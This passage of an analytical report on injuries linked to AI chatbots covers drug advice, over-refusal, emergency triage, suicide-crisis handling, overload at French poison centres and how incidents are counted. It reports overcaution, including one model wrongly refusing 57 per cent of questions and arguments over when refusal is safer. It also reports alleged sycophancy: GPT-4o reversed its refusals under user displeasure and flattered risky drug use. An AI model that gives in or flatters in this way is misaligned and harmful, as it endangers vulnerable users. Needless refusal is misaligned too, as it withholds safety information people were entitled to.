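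A chatbot also can't examine anyone. A doctor in the room with Nelson could have checked his breathing and noticed whether he was drowsy or had been drinking. ChatGPT had only what he typed, and its advice depended on a fact it had not asked about. Smolin puts part of the blame on this failure to ask follow-up questions. Asking would have helped, although someone already intoxicated may not answer accurately.

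Finally, a fixed refusal is harder for a user to overturn by persisting. The parents allege that GPT-4o reversed its position when Nelson showed even mild displeasure. A model that judges each question separately can give in on any of the hundreds of questions a heavy user asks in a month. A simple rule is also easier to test and enforce.

It is hard to decide what the rule should cover. A rule about illicit drugs might have missed Nelson's first question, which was about a product on open sale, and would have missed Bowen Wan's, which was about her own epilepsy medicine. A rule broad enough to catch both would block people who only want to know whether two of their prescriptions are safe together. Refusing questions that a model could safely answer is called over-refusal, and it can be very common. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which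 a version of Meta's Llama had the lowest rate of false answers but wrongly refused 57 per cent of the questions. It refused because it was uncertain, not because the questions were dangerous, but caution about danger also leads models to refuse questions they could safely answer.

Whether a chatbot should refuse depends on how its answers compare with what people would find or do without them. Rob Eleveld, whose organisation campaigns for AI regulation, told SFGATE there was "zero chance" of general-purpose models being safe on health and drugs, because they learn from everything on the internet. No adviser, including a doctor, is safe by that standard.

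### What pharmacists have to do

Harm reduction accepts that prevention has limits. In *AI Governance*, Wagner, Doerr and Schmit apply the idea to regulation and describe its premise as choosing practical measures that reduce harm over an ideal solution that faces practical obstacles. Ideally, Nelson would not have taken drugs, but ChatGPT's first refusal didn't stop him, and it left him without the safety information he had asked for.

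Supporters of this view take pharmacists as their model because American courts have already worked out much of what someone who advises on drugs owes the person taking them. In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a pharmacy supplied a headache medicine with directions that gave no maximum dose, and the patient was poisoned after using too much. The pharmacy argued it had only followed the doctor's prescription. A Pennsylvania court held that it should have checked, and the jury put 65 per cent of the fault on the pharmacy.

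In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), a pharmacy's computer had a woman's allergy on record and flagged her new prescription as dangerous, but the pharmacist overrode the alert and told neither her nor her doctor. The Illinois Supreme Court found a narrow duty to warn, since the pharmacy had the information and a telephone call would have been enough. In *Cottam v. CVS* (2002), a pharmacy gave a patient a short list of side effects that omitted a serious one. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld a $357,000 verdict, reasoning that a pharmacy that undertakes to inform a patient must do so completely.

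In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the patient is using it up unreasonably fast. Supporters of harm reduction turn duties like this one into five rules for chatbots.

| Rule | Closest duty of a pharmacist | Application to Nelson |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only what is acutely dangerous | Stop unsafe refills (*Hooks*) | No specific instructions on the last night |
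| Give accurate and complete information | Leave out no serious risk (*Cottam*) | An explanation of why the danger was so great |
| Warn without judging, and point to care | Warn of a known danger (*Happel*) | The number of a poison centre, and advice that his symptom might need treatment |
| Keep as little data as possible | Act on what is already known (*Happel*) | Use of what he had just typed |
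| Be open about the chatbot's limits | Send patients to the prescriber when a question goes beyond pharmacy | A plain statement that it could not assess him |

The rules would still stop a chatbot from naming suppliers, explaining how to make a drug or helping anyone avoid the police. Supporters point to *Conant v. Walters* (2002), in which a federal appeals court protected doctors who recommended marijuana to patients but distinguished recommending the drug from helping patients obtain it. That protection may not extend to chatbots, because *Garcia* left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

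The table shows that the two sides agree about Nelson's last night, when both would have withheld the specific instructions. They disagree about November 2023, when he got a strict refusal. A chatbot following the five rules would instead have explained the risks of the supplement and the signs of an overdose.

The comparison with pharmacists has weaknesses. Unlike a chatbot, a pharmacist has a licence, meets the patient and usually works from a doctor's prescription. *Hooks* also supports refusal as much as harm reduction, but the pharmacist has to refuse only the drug and can still talk to the patient. Refusing the drug is a form of means restriction because it puts a physical obstacle in the patient's way. A chatbot has no drugs to withhold, so its refusal removes only information.

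The rules also conflict. Noticing a pattern that builds up over 18 months requires keeping records for 18 months, which the fourth rule discourages. Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT stored the fact that he had a "severe" substance use disorder and used it to tailor its advice. If so, the company's record-keeping had already reduced his privacy without making him safer.

The praise for his "harm reduction instincts" also shows that a model can use the language of harm reduction while encouraging the risky act. A developer would therefore have to test what the answers lead people to do rather than how they sound.

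### When refusal reduces dangerous answers

The disagreement about displacement, meaning that refused users ask elsewhere, can be put as a simple condition. Suppose a share p of the model's answers to some type of question are dangerous. If the model refuses instead, a share s of the people ask elsewhere, and a share q of the answers they get there are dangerous. Out of N people who ask one question each, N × p get a dangerous answer if the model answers, and N × s × q if it refuses. Refusal lowers the number only if

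s × q < p.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a dangerous answer 1 per cent of the time and other sources do so 3 per cent of the time. If the model refuses and 60 per cent of people ask elsewhere, 1.8 per cent of all those who asked get a dangerous answer, so refusal makes things worse. If only 20 per cent ask elsewhere, the figure is 0.6 per cent and refusal helps. The break-even share is p/q, the model's rate divided by the rate elsewhere, which here is one in three.

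Refusing can be the right policy for one model and the wrong one for another. In the DailySafe tests of everyday dangers, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to handle the risk in 7.3 per cent of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 45 per cent. If Opus refused such questions and the users who asked elsewhere all went to Sonnet, refusal would reduce unsafe answers only if fewer than about 16 per cent of users switched. If Sonnet refused, refusal would reduce unsafe answers even if all its users switched to Opus. These tests did not cover drug use, but they suggest that refusal makes more sense for weak models than for strong ones, and less sense as models improve.

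The rate also depends on the question. When almost any specific answer would be dangerous, as on Nelson's last night, p is close to 100 per cent and refusal lowers the number wherever people go next. For a question about the signs of an overdose, a good model's rate may be close to zero, so refusal can hardly improve on that.

The rates p and q may not be independent. SFGATE noticed that some of ChatGPT's wording on a cough medicine was common on Reddit, and suggested that forum posts could have influenced the answers. If so, a user who is refused and goes to Reddit might get much the same advice, but probably without the confident tone or personal flattery.

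The condition has a larger gap, because it counts dangerous answers rather than injuries and so ignores people who ask nobody else. Some of them may drop the plan, as supporters of refusal hope, and others may go ahead knowing less. In the example where 20 per cent ask elsewhere, 0.6 per cent of people are injured if every dangerous answer leads to an injury. If 1 per cent of the remaining 80 per cent are also hurt for lack of a warning, that adds 0.8 points, and 1.4 per cent of people are injured, compared with 1 per cent if the model answers. Refusal then causes more injuries than it prevents, although it reduces dangerous answers. If it instead persuades most of the people who ask nobody else to stop, it does more good than the condition suggests.

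### What people do after a refusal

No published study seems to have measured how often leading chatbots refuse questions about drugs, where people turn afterwards, or whether they end up safer. Young people rely heavily on friends and social media for sensitive health topics, but this doesn't show that a chatbot's refusal sends them to those sources.

The nearest evidence comes from mental health. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. Some gave up afterwards, and one switched to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Professionals rated example refusals 4.07 on average and users rated them 3.64, on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Taken together, the two groups thought the long-term effects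 were better than the immediate ones. The study shows that refusals can send people elsewhere, but it is far too small to estimate how often.

In a larger experiment, Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 exchanges with an AI system, including correct answers, false answers and, for most groups, refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers but preferred false answers to refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Occasional refusals did not make them trust the system's other answers more.

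People with a strong wish for definite answers judged refusing systems more harshly and were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. If people leave systems they dislike, refusals may drive away those who are less able to spot bad advice elsewhere. The experiment couldn't test this because participants couldn't turn to another source. The questions were also general, and the refusals cited missing or conflicting information rather than danger.

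Explaining a refusal somewhat improves how users respond to it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to safety rules, explained refusals scored closer to full answers than bare refusals did on all seven measures of users' perceptions. Nahar and colleagues found that explanations raised satisfaction only when refusals were rare. A company that wants people to accept its refusals therefore has a reason to reserve them for the most dangerous questions.

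A better study is feasible, because researchers have already collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers. If the volunteers also shared their browsing records, researchers could compare what each person searched for in the hour after a refusal with what similar people did after an answer. Until someone does this, any law that requires or forbids refusals rests on a guess about s.

### Programmes outside chatbots

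Harm reduction has a long record with illegal drugs. To prevent infections, 37 American states authorise, by law or regulation, programmes that give clean syringes to people who inject drugs. In New York City, new HIV infections in this group fell from 3.55 per 100 people a year in 1990–92 to 0.77 in 1999–2002, while the number of syringes exchanged rose greatly. This timing is consistent with the exchanges having helped, though other changes may have contributed. All 50 states have also made it easier by law to get naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, and research has linked these laws to a fall of 9 to 11 per cent in opioid deaths.

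Decades of research on syringe exchanges, naloxone and supervised places to take drugs have generally not found that these programmes encourage drug use, which critics had feared. This has quickly changed attitudes. In 2021 most US states still classed strips that test drugs for fentanyl, a very strong opioid, as illegal drug equipment. By August 2024 at least 46 had legalised them.

This is good evidence against the idea that people should get help only if they stop the risky behaviour. It applies less well to chatbots, because nearly all these programmes hand out something physical. A clean syringe changes the vehicle in Haddon's sense, and naloxone limits the damage after the event. A chatbot provides only text, so it is more like the education campaigns that have often disappointed injury researchers. Staff at a syringe exchange also see the people they help and can notice when someone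 is getting worse. A chatbot could still make these programmes more useful by telling people where to find them and how to recognise an overdose.

### Why suicide is different

Harm reduction assumes that the person wants to avoid injury, as Nelson did when he wrote that he was afraid of overdosing. Someone in a suicidal crisis can instead use accurate information about what is lethal to harm themselves. Because such crises are often brief, delaying access to that information can save a life, as delaying access to the means can.

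The condition gives the same result. Any answer that describes a method is dangerous, so p is 100 per cent. Refusing therefore can't do worse than answering, however many people ask elsewhere.

Withholding this information doesn't require ending the conversation, and developers disagree about what to do next. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested chatbots with a user who had suicidal thoughts and repeatedly declined outside help. Depending on the chatbot, between 3 per cent and nearly 100 per cent of replies still urged the user to seek help. Four Claude models rarely did so after the user declined, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept urging outside help through almost all of ten refusals, but it asked about safety in fewer than 1 per cent of its replies once the user changed the subject. The test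 doesn't show which approach protects people better.

A chatbot can't always tell whether someone asking about a lethal dose wants to avoid an overdose or is planning suicide. In December 2024 Nelson asked ChatGPT what amount would kill a person and told it not to dodge the question. He may have wanted to know what to avoid, but someone planning suicide could have typed the same words. In both cases, the safest reply is to withhold the figure, ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide, and explain which symptoms need an ambulance. Someone who only fears an overdose loses little by not getting the figure, because no single amount is a safe limit for everyone.

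## Do referrals to emergency help limit the damage?

A chatbot can still affect how badly someone is hurt after they have swallowed a poison or fallen, when it is too late to prevent the event by withholding dangerous advice. In the "during" and "after" rows of the matrix, it does this mainly through referral, which means advising the user to contact a doctor, poison centre, crisis line or emergency service. Chatbots sometimes miss emergencies, and they also send healthy people to services that are too small to handle them.

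### What a chatbot can do after the exposure begins

The model first has to detect an exposure, and users rarely describe it as one. If the bromide patient went back to ChatGPT, he probably asked about acne or tiredness, not poisoning. Once the model detects an exposure, it can tell the user to end it, for example by not eating any more of the product or by leaving a room full of fumes. It can also explain first aid, refer the user to someone who can treat them and, in some products, alert a parent or a human reviewer.

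Apart from the alert, all of this is active protection, and many people don't follow the advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 53 per cent of people whose cases a tool had rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have recovered or gone elsewhere, but a correct referral doesn't guarantee treatment.

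The model also has to stick to its advice, which ChatGPT did not do after Sam Nelson's earlier overdose. A developer could prevent the model from withdrawing an emergency referral until someone has examined the person, whatever the user types. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule.

### How time changes the outcome

Delay is most dangerous when the heart stops. *Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o*, a study of resuscitation training, counts early CPR by a bystander among the most critical factors in survival. A common rule of thumb is that the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 per cent for each minute without CPR or defibrillation. An ambulance may arrive too late, so the person in the room needs instructions immediately.

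Poisoning is harder to judge. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* notes that the symptoms are often vague and that doctors have limited time to remove the poison or give an antidote. A referral can therefore be most valuable when the person still feels well and seems least to need it.

In a fall, the exposure ends before anyone can type a message, so a chatbot can only help with what follows, such as controlling bleeding or warning people not to move someone with a neck injury. In a slow poisoning, most of the damage may still be avoidable. If someone had recognised the bromide exposure after one month instead of three, the man would have avoided two-thirds of it, and a call to a poison centre might have been enough. But a slow poisoning has no obvious starting moment, so the model's memory and ability to ask good questions matter more than its speed.

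### First-aid advice

Early chatbots often got first aid wrong. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a systematic review, describes a test in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave incorrect advice on heart attacks in 25 per cent of its answers for the United States and the Gambia, and 45 per cent for India. In another test, the chatbot had to guide a bystander through CPR as an ambulance dispatcher would. The chatbot failed to ask for the address in five of ten attempts when the bystander was unsure whether the victim was breathing.

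*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested two later models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on five emergencies, including a drowning and a lightning strike. Both models scored full marks for identifying the problem and its urgency. Claude also scored full marks for its first-aid advice on what to do until help arrives, while GPT-4o scored 1.5 out of 2. Five textbook cases are too few to reveal rare errors.

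Where there is no phone signal, an answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance is useless. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026, *HandsOnAid*) trained a small model that runs on a phone without a connection and tested it on 41 emergencies. An answer scored 5 if an untrained person could follow it alone, and at most 2 if it only recommended calling for help. The best version averaged 2.51. None of its answers scored 5, and eight of the 41 contained an instruction that at least one of the four AI judges considered dangerous. A medical professional who marked some of the answers without knowing which version had produced them gave similar scores.

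The score may be low partly because the test followed Australian and New Zealand guidance and counted abdominal thrusts for choking as dangerous, although American guidelines recommend them. Even so, a small model seems a poor choice for common emergencies. The American Red Cross already has an app that stores instructions on the phone, and a model could simply help the user find the right page.

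### Missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative's reassurance. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

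The AI rated the urgency too low in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It rated the urgency too high in 83 of 128 answers about non-urgent cases, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment, but never sent these patients to an emergency department. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, it missed none in 128 answers.

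The difficult cases involved worsening illnesses. In one answer, ChatGPT Health noted an early sign that an asthma patient wasn't breathing well enough, then discounted it partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

News reports often quote the resulting figure of 52 per cent, but it comes from four descriptions of only two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four descriptions to six other models. The models rated the emergencies too low 17 per cent of the time in the original format, 50 per cent when they answered a patient-style message in prose, and 21 per cent when they answered that message with a single letter.

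Every prose answer that counted as a miss recommended seeing a doctor the same day. Many also told the patient to go to an emergency department if a blood test at home was abnormal or the symptoms returned. A doctor who reviewed the cases did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results can't rule out a problem with it. DHInsights reported a related objection from OpenAI, that the product is meant for conversations with follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that it was unlikely to do better with the incomplete descriptions that real patients give. Follow-up questions could correct a poor first answer, but someone struggling to breathe may not send a second message. The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues probably found a real weakness in how ChatGPT Health judges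 illnesses that get worse, but not the share of all emergencies it misses.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that 763 of the chatbots' 786 errors overstated the urgency. The chatbots rated only 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies too low. In those cases, they often identified that the person was seriously unwell but gave a lower urgency rating because there was no suicidal intent or violence.

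Newer models still differ a great deal. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on questions about breathing problems. The table shows its results alongside those of the other two studies. The figures in the last column are not directly comparable between studies because they come from different groups of cases.

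| Test | Serious cases rated too low | Cases rated too urgent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, general medicine | 52% of emergencies | 65% of non-urgent cases |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatry | 5.5% of emergencies | About 61% of less urgent cases |
| ChatGPT-5.5, breathing problems | 8% of high-risk cases | 5% of all answers |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, breathing problems | 16% of high-risk cases | 7% of all answers |
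| Grok 4.1, breathing problems | 22% of high-risk cases | 7% of all answers |

The psychiatric results suggest that a chatbot can avoid missing emergencies by treating nearly everything as urgent. But on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 had the lowest rates of both missed emergencies and false alarms, so a better model can sometimes reduce both.

### Responses to a suicidal crisis

*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers. Chatbots generally responded with empathy and rarely gave obviously harmful replies unless someone tried to get round the safeguards. But they often missed indirect signs of risk, did not ask about risk unprompted, and took several messages to offer a crisis line.

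None of the chatbots suggested, unprompted, that the user make dangerous items harder to reach. This gap is striking given the evidence for means restriction. A chatbot could suggest asking a trusted person to keep such items until the crisis passes.

Crisis messages can also be unreliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT Health showed its banner linking to the American crisis line for only four. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the description covered only symptoms, and in none of 16 when it also included normal test results. Normal results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports a test of three chatbots, in which the best gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases and the worst in four.

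AI companies respond to users in crisis in different ways. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compares the companies' public policies as of February 2026. It was written for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and campaigners.

| Company | Main response to a suicidal crisis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A classifier triggers a banner with crisis resources |
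| OpenAI | ChatGPT offers empathy, calming exercises and a crisis line |
| Google | Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation |
| Meta | Developers who use its Llama models can choose to turn on filters and banners |
| xAI | Grok shares crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently |
| DeepSeek | No public policy found |

Some companies pass messages about imminent danger to human reviewers. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported users to the police over self-harm or connected them directly to a person who could help. ChatGPT's parental controls go further for teenagers by letting OpenAI alert a linked parent if it detects signs of acute distress.

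How a chatbot refers someone may matter as much as whether it does. In a "warm handoff", a clinician personally introduces the patient to the next service. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A user who is shown a phone number on a screen has to do much more themselves. According to Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, some users prefer talking to AI and don't want to be referred to a person.

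An alert to someone else is closer to passive protection, because it can work when the user is unable or unwilling to seek help. Its main weakness is that nobody can predict suicide well. Robert Litman, who helped found the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide within a couple of years. Most alerts would therefore concern people who would have survived without one, although some of them might still benefit. Alerts might also lead some users to stop confiding in the chatbot, since some people already avoid crisis lines for fear of an involuntary hospital stay.

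Letting users choose a contact in advance would reduce these problems. An alert is also easier to justify in an accidental poisoning, where the danger is immediate and the person wants to survive. The alert could include what the person had swallowed, which the bromide patient did not tell his doctors at first.

### The surge at French poison centres

Poison centres advise the public and hospitals by telephone. Their advice can spare people a trip to hospital. *Tele-triaging*, a study of an Australian centre, cites an estimate that such centres save the country's health system about A$10 million a year.

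France has eight centres. Noovo Info's *Manger du moisi, c’est grave?* (2026), an AFP report of 26 November, describes a surge in calls since the summer.

| Centre | Rise in calls | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Up to more than 100% | Since 23 July |
| Marseille | 78%, then 140% | July and August, then recently |
| Bordeaux | 51% | July and August |
| Lyon | 33% | July and August |
| Toulouse | 22% | July and August |

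Staff blame AI. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, told AFP that at least half of callers mention consulting Google, ChatGPT or similar. Some apologise for calling about something that seems minor, but say the AI frightened them and gave them the number. Callers have asked about a yoghurt one day past its date and a salad that had a slug in it.

The Marseille poison centre receives 40 calls an hour between 6.30 and 10 in the evening, and one person covers the night. Emergency doctors use the same line when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. On 14 October, the association of French poison centres asked the health ministry for €2 million a year to deal with the extra calls. The ministry told AFP that it was studying solutions.

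The timing supports the staff's explanation. Denis (2026), in *Claude gaining ground on ChatGPT, but Google still thrives*, confirms that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, reached France on 23 July. There was also no obvious wave of illness. Santé publique France's *SOS Médecins Network Newsletter, July 29, 2026* (2026) covers a network of doctors who see urgent cases. Between 20 and 26 July, their activity was stable among people aged 15 to 74 and fell by 20 per cent among children. Digestive complaints among people aged 15 to 74 rose by 6 per cent, or only 78 cases. The *SOS Médecins Network Newsletter, August 5, 2026* shows no general rise the following week.

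Other causes may have contributed. Summer brings picnics, wild plants and tourists, so the fair comparison is with the same months of 2025. Some poisonings were already increasing. Anses' *Rapport d'activité 2025 toxicovigilance* (2026), from France's health safety agency, lists warnings about nitrous oxide and products containing CBD. Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) reports that Belgium's poison centre had 64,775 contacts in 2025, its second-highest number. These trends could explain a gradual increase, but hardly a doubling that began in one week. Google's summaries reached Marseille and Toulouse at the same time, so it is also unclear why the rise was more than three times as large in Marseille.

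The share of callers who mention AI doesn't show how many calls AI caused. If calls double from 100 to 200 and half the callers mention Google or ChatGPT, AI accounts for the whole rise only if none of the 100 who mention them would have called otherwise. Some probably would have, since people were already searching Google about poisons before July. So AI Overviews probably caused much of the surge, but not necessarily all of it. Google could find out more by randomly varying when its summaries recommend calling and comparing how many people call.

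A call about a yoghurt has some value if it reassures someone who would otherwise have gone to hospital. Yophy (2026) also warns in *Google et ChatGPT* that the centres' complaints should not discourage people with a real reason to suspect poisoning from calling.

### Missed and needless referrals

Invented numbers show why so many callers turn out to be well. Suppose 10,000 worried users ask a chatbot about something they have swallowed, and 100 of them are truly poisoned. The chatbot refers 95 per cent of the real cases and 40 per cent of the harmless ones. If everyone follows the advice, the poison centre receives

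(0.95 × 100) + (0.40 × 9,900) = 95 + 3,960 = 4,055 calls,

of which 2.3 per cent are real. If the chatbot refers only 10 per cent of the harmless cases, the centre receives 1,085 calls, of which 8.8 per cent are real. The same 95 poisoned people get help, with almost three-quarters fewer calls.

In practice, a stricter rule may miss more real cases. If it refers 90 per cent of them instead of 95, five more poisoned people go without a referral, and there are 2,975 fewer calls. To a developer thinking about one user at a time, this looks like a bad trade-off. If missing a poisoning is 1,000 times as bad as making a needless call, the chatbot should refer anyone whose chance of being poisoned is above about one in 1,000.

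But callers share a telephone line, and waiting times rise much faster than the number of calls. In the simplest model of a queue with one person answering,

average wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ)),

where λ is the number of calls per hour and μ is the number that person can handle. If a nurse can handle six calls an hour and receives three, callers wait ten minutes on average. If calls rise by 60 per cent, the average wait is 40 minutes. If they double, the queue keeps growing.

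If referring more people makes waits longer, fewer poisoned people can end up getting help. If one in ten poisoned callers gives up waiting under the broad rule, only about 85 of the 95 it refers get through. If the stricter rule keeps waits short enough that no one gives up, all 90 poisoned people it refers get through.

A developer has little incentive to consider the burden of needless calls to poison centres. Someone may sue the developer if its chatbot misses their poisoning, but needless calls burden the poison centre, its other callers and its funders.

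The best way to reduce needless calls is for the chatbot to ask what the person swallowed, how much, when, how old they are and whether they have symptoms. For a yoghurt one day past its date, it can usually reassure the user and describe the symptoms that would warrant a call. Chatbots often give such conditional advice already. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found it in about 60 per cent of the prose answers in their tests.

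The French centres are considering a recorded message that asks people without symptoms to call back during office hours. This would relieve the night staff, but it could be dangerous for someone whose poison takes hours to act but needs early treatment. A separate line for hospitals would be safer, because it would protect the sickest patients however many worried people call.

The centres are also considering adding more information to their websites, as their Belgian counterparts have done, though it is too early to know whether this has helped. Katharina Von Fabeck, who runs the Marseille centre, told AFP that the companies behind Google, Mistral, ChatGPT and Claude had not yet replied to a request to improve their answers. Poison centres know which common exposures are harmless and which need urgent treatment even without symptoms, so the companies could start by asking them for a list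 of both.

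## Can these injuries be counted?

French poison centres can count the increase in callers but not the increase in poisonings. Injury researchers normally begin with counts, which show how common an injury is and whether a measure against it has worked. AI-mediated injury has almost no counts, only single cases, which show what can happen but not how often. Hutnyan (2026) writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that "next to nothing" is known about how patients use general-purpose chatbots. That is a little too strong, since researchers have collected thousands of real health conversations, but they didn't follow the users to find out who got hurt.

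### What a rate needs

A rate is the number of cases divided by exposure, the amount of use that could have led to a case. Twenty injuries in ten million health conversations would be a rate of two per million. To calculate a rate, researchers need a case definition (a rule for what counts as a case), a way to find the cases, and a measure of exposure.

A case definition for AI-mediated injury could require that a clinician has found bodily harm, that the person had earlier received advice from an AI system, that they followed it, by acting or by not acting, and that the advice made the harm more likely. The last condition takes judgment, but without it the definition would include an ankle sprained on the way to a doctor the AI recommended. Investigators of disease outbreaks often grade cases as confirmed, probable or possible, and the same grades would be useful here. A case might be confirmed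 if both the medical record and the conversation survive, and probable if the medical record survives but the conversation is known only from the patient's account, as with the bromide poisoning.

Existing definitions of an AI incident are broader and don't agree with each other. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) compares them. The AI Incident Database, a public non-profit collection, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD requires actual harm. There is also no settled view on whether a recurring fault is one incident or many. For injury prevention, each injured person should count as one case, as each death does in road statistics. Near misses are worth recording too, but separately.

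Exposure to AI is hard to define. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, April 2026) borrows the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from air pollution research. Personal exposure is a person's deliberate use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure reaches people whether or not they choose it, through search rankings, hospital software or other people who use AI. A baby whose parent follows a chatbot's advice about water has only ambient exposure, so a study that counts only chatbot users would miss the baby.

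Parikh and colleagues illustrate personal exposure with a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults, in which 57 per cent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose and 17 per cent used AI for health, including symptom checkers and fitness apps. Health use was highest among Black adults, at 30 per cent, compared with 16 per cent of White and 9 per cent of Hispanic adults, though these groups were small. If the advice injures people, Black Americans may be hurt disproportionately. The survey can't show whether they are, and Parikh and colleagues know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

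### When reports rise and the rate falls

Reports can increase because a product is becoming more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists have become more interested. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations. They begin with a question in a fixed form: how many harmful events happen per period among some group with some opportunity for harm? They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods.

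The main example concerns conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counted as a harmful event if the chatbot encouraged either or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | About 4 million | About 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
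| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds while the share of conversations that contained one almost halved. Readers need both figures, because the number alone would suggest that chatbots were getting worse, while the share alone might hide that more people were receiving harmful responses.

The example is more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as a measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues found no direct count of such conversations, so they multiplied estimates of the number of American chatbot users by OpenAI's figure that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then applied OpenAI's published failure rates for its own models on difficult conversations, which fell from about 60 to 8 per cent over the two years. The improvement in the table therefore comes entirely from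 one company's test results, which they also applied to its competitors. Those results cover only what chatbots wrote, and nobody knows how many of these users were injured.

The method sorts each type of harm into one of four groups.

| | Less harm per use | More harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| Use is growing | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Use is shrinking | Concentrating is ruled out; harm is receding | Concentrating |

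Mengesha and colleagues classified the self-harm example as "mitigating". When they allowed for the uncertainty in their estimates, that label had a weight of 58.6 per cent, against 9.8 per cent for "escalating" and 31.6 per cent for no classification.

They also recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The range for physical injuries from AI advice is probably that wide at present. The publicly known cases would fit on a few pages, but if one in every 100,000 people who ask ChatGPT about health in a given week were injured as a result, there would be about 120,000 injuries a year.

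### Counting from the press

The two best-known collections of AI incidents rely mainly on news reports. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database and human editors check them, while the OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the database held 1,460 incidents, and the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

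An injury appears in these collections only if someone notices it, connects it with AI, records it and tells someone who publishes it, and an editor or program then finds the report and decides that it meets the criteria. If half the cases survived each of these six steps, fewer than 2 per cent would appear. Dramatic injuries to English speakers are the most likely to be included. A man in a small town who ruins his kidneys with a supplement has very little chance of being counted, especially if he never mentions the chatbot.

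The same collections also overcount. In the OECD's monitor, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 that matched their self-harm question, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. Duplicates arise partly because the software groups articles in a four-day window, so later coverage of the same death can become a new incident. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, similarly found 36 unique cases in 71 articles.

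An entry can also represent many people, or no specific person. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) lists a Danish study of 54,000 patients as a single entry. OECD's *AI Chatbots Facilitate Violence and Harm, Raise Mental Health and Safety Concerns* combines investigations of planned attacks with a study of medical answers, and the software labelled the combined entry a physical injury.

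*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well press-based counts track the actual number of incidents. It used driverless cars because California requires companies that test them to report the miles driven and to report every collision within ten days. These reports give a fairly complete count of collisions and a measure of exposure.

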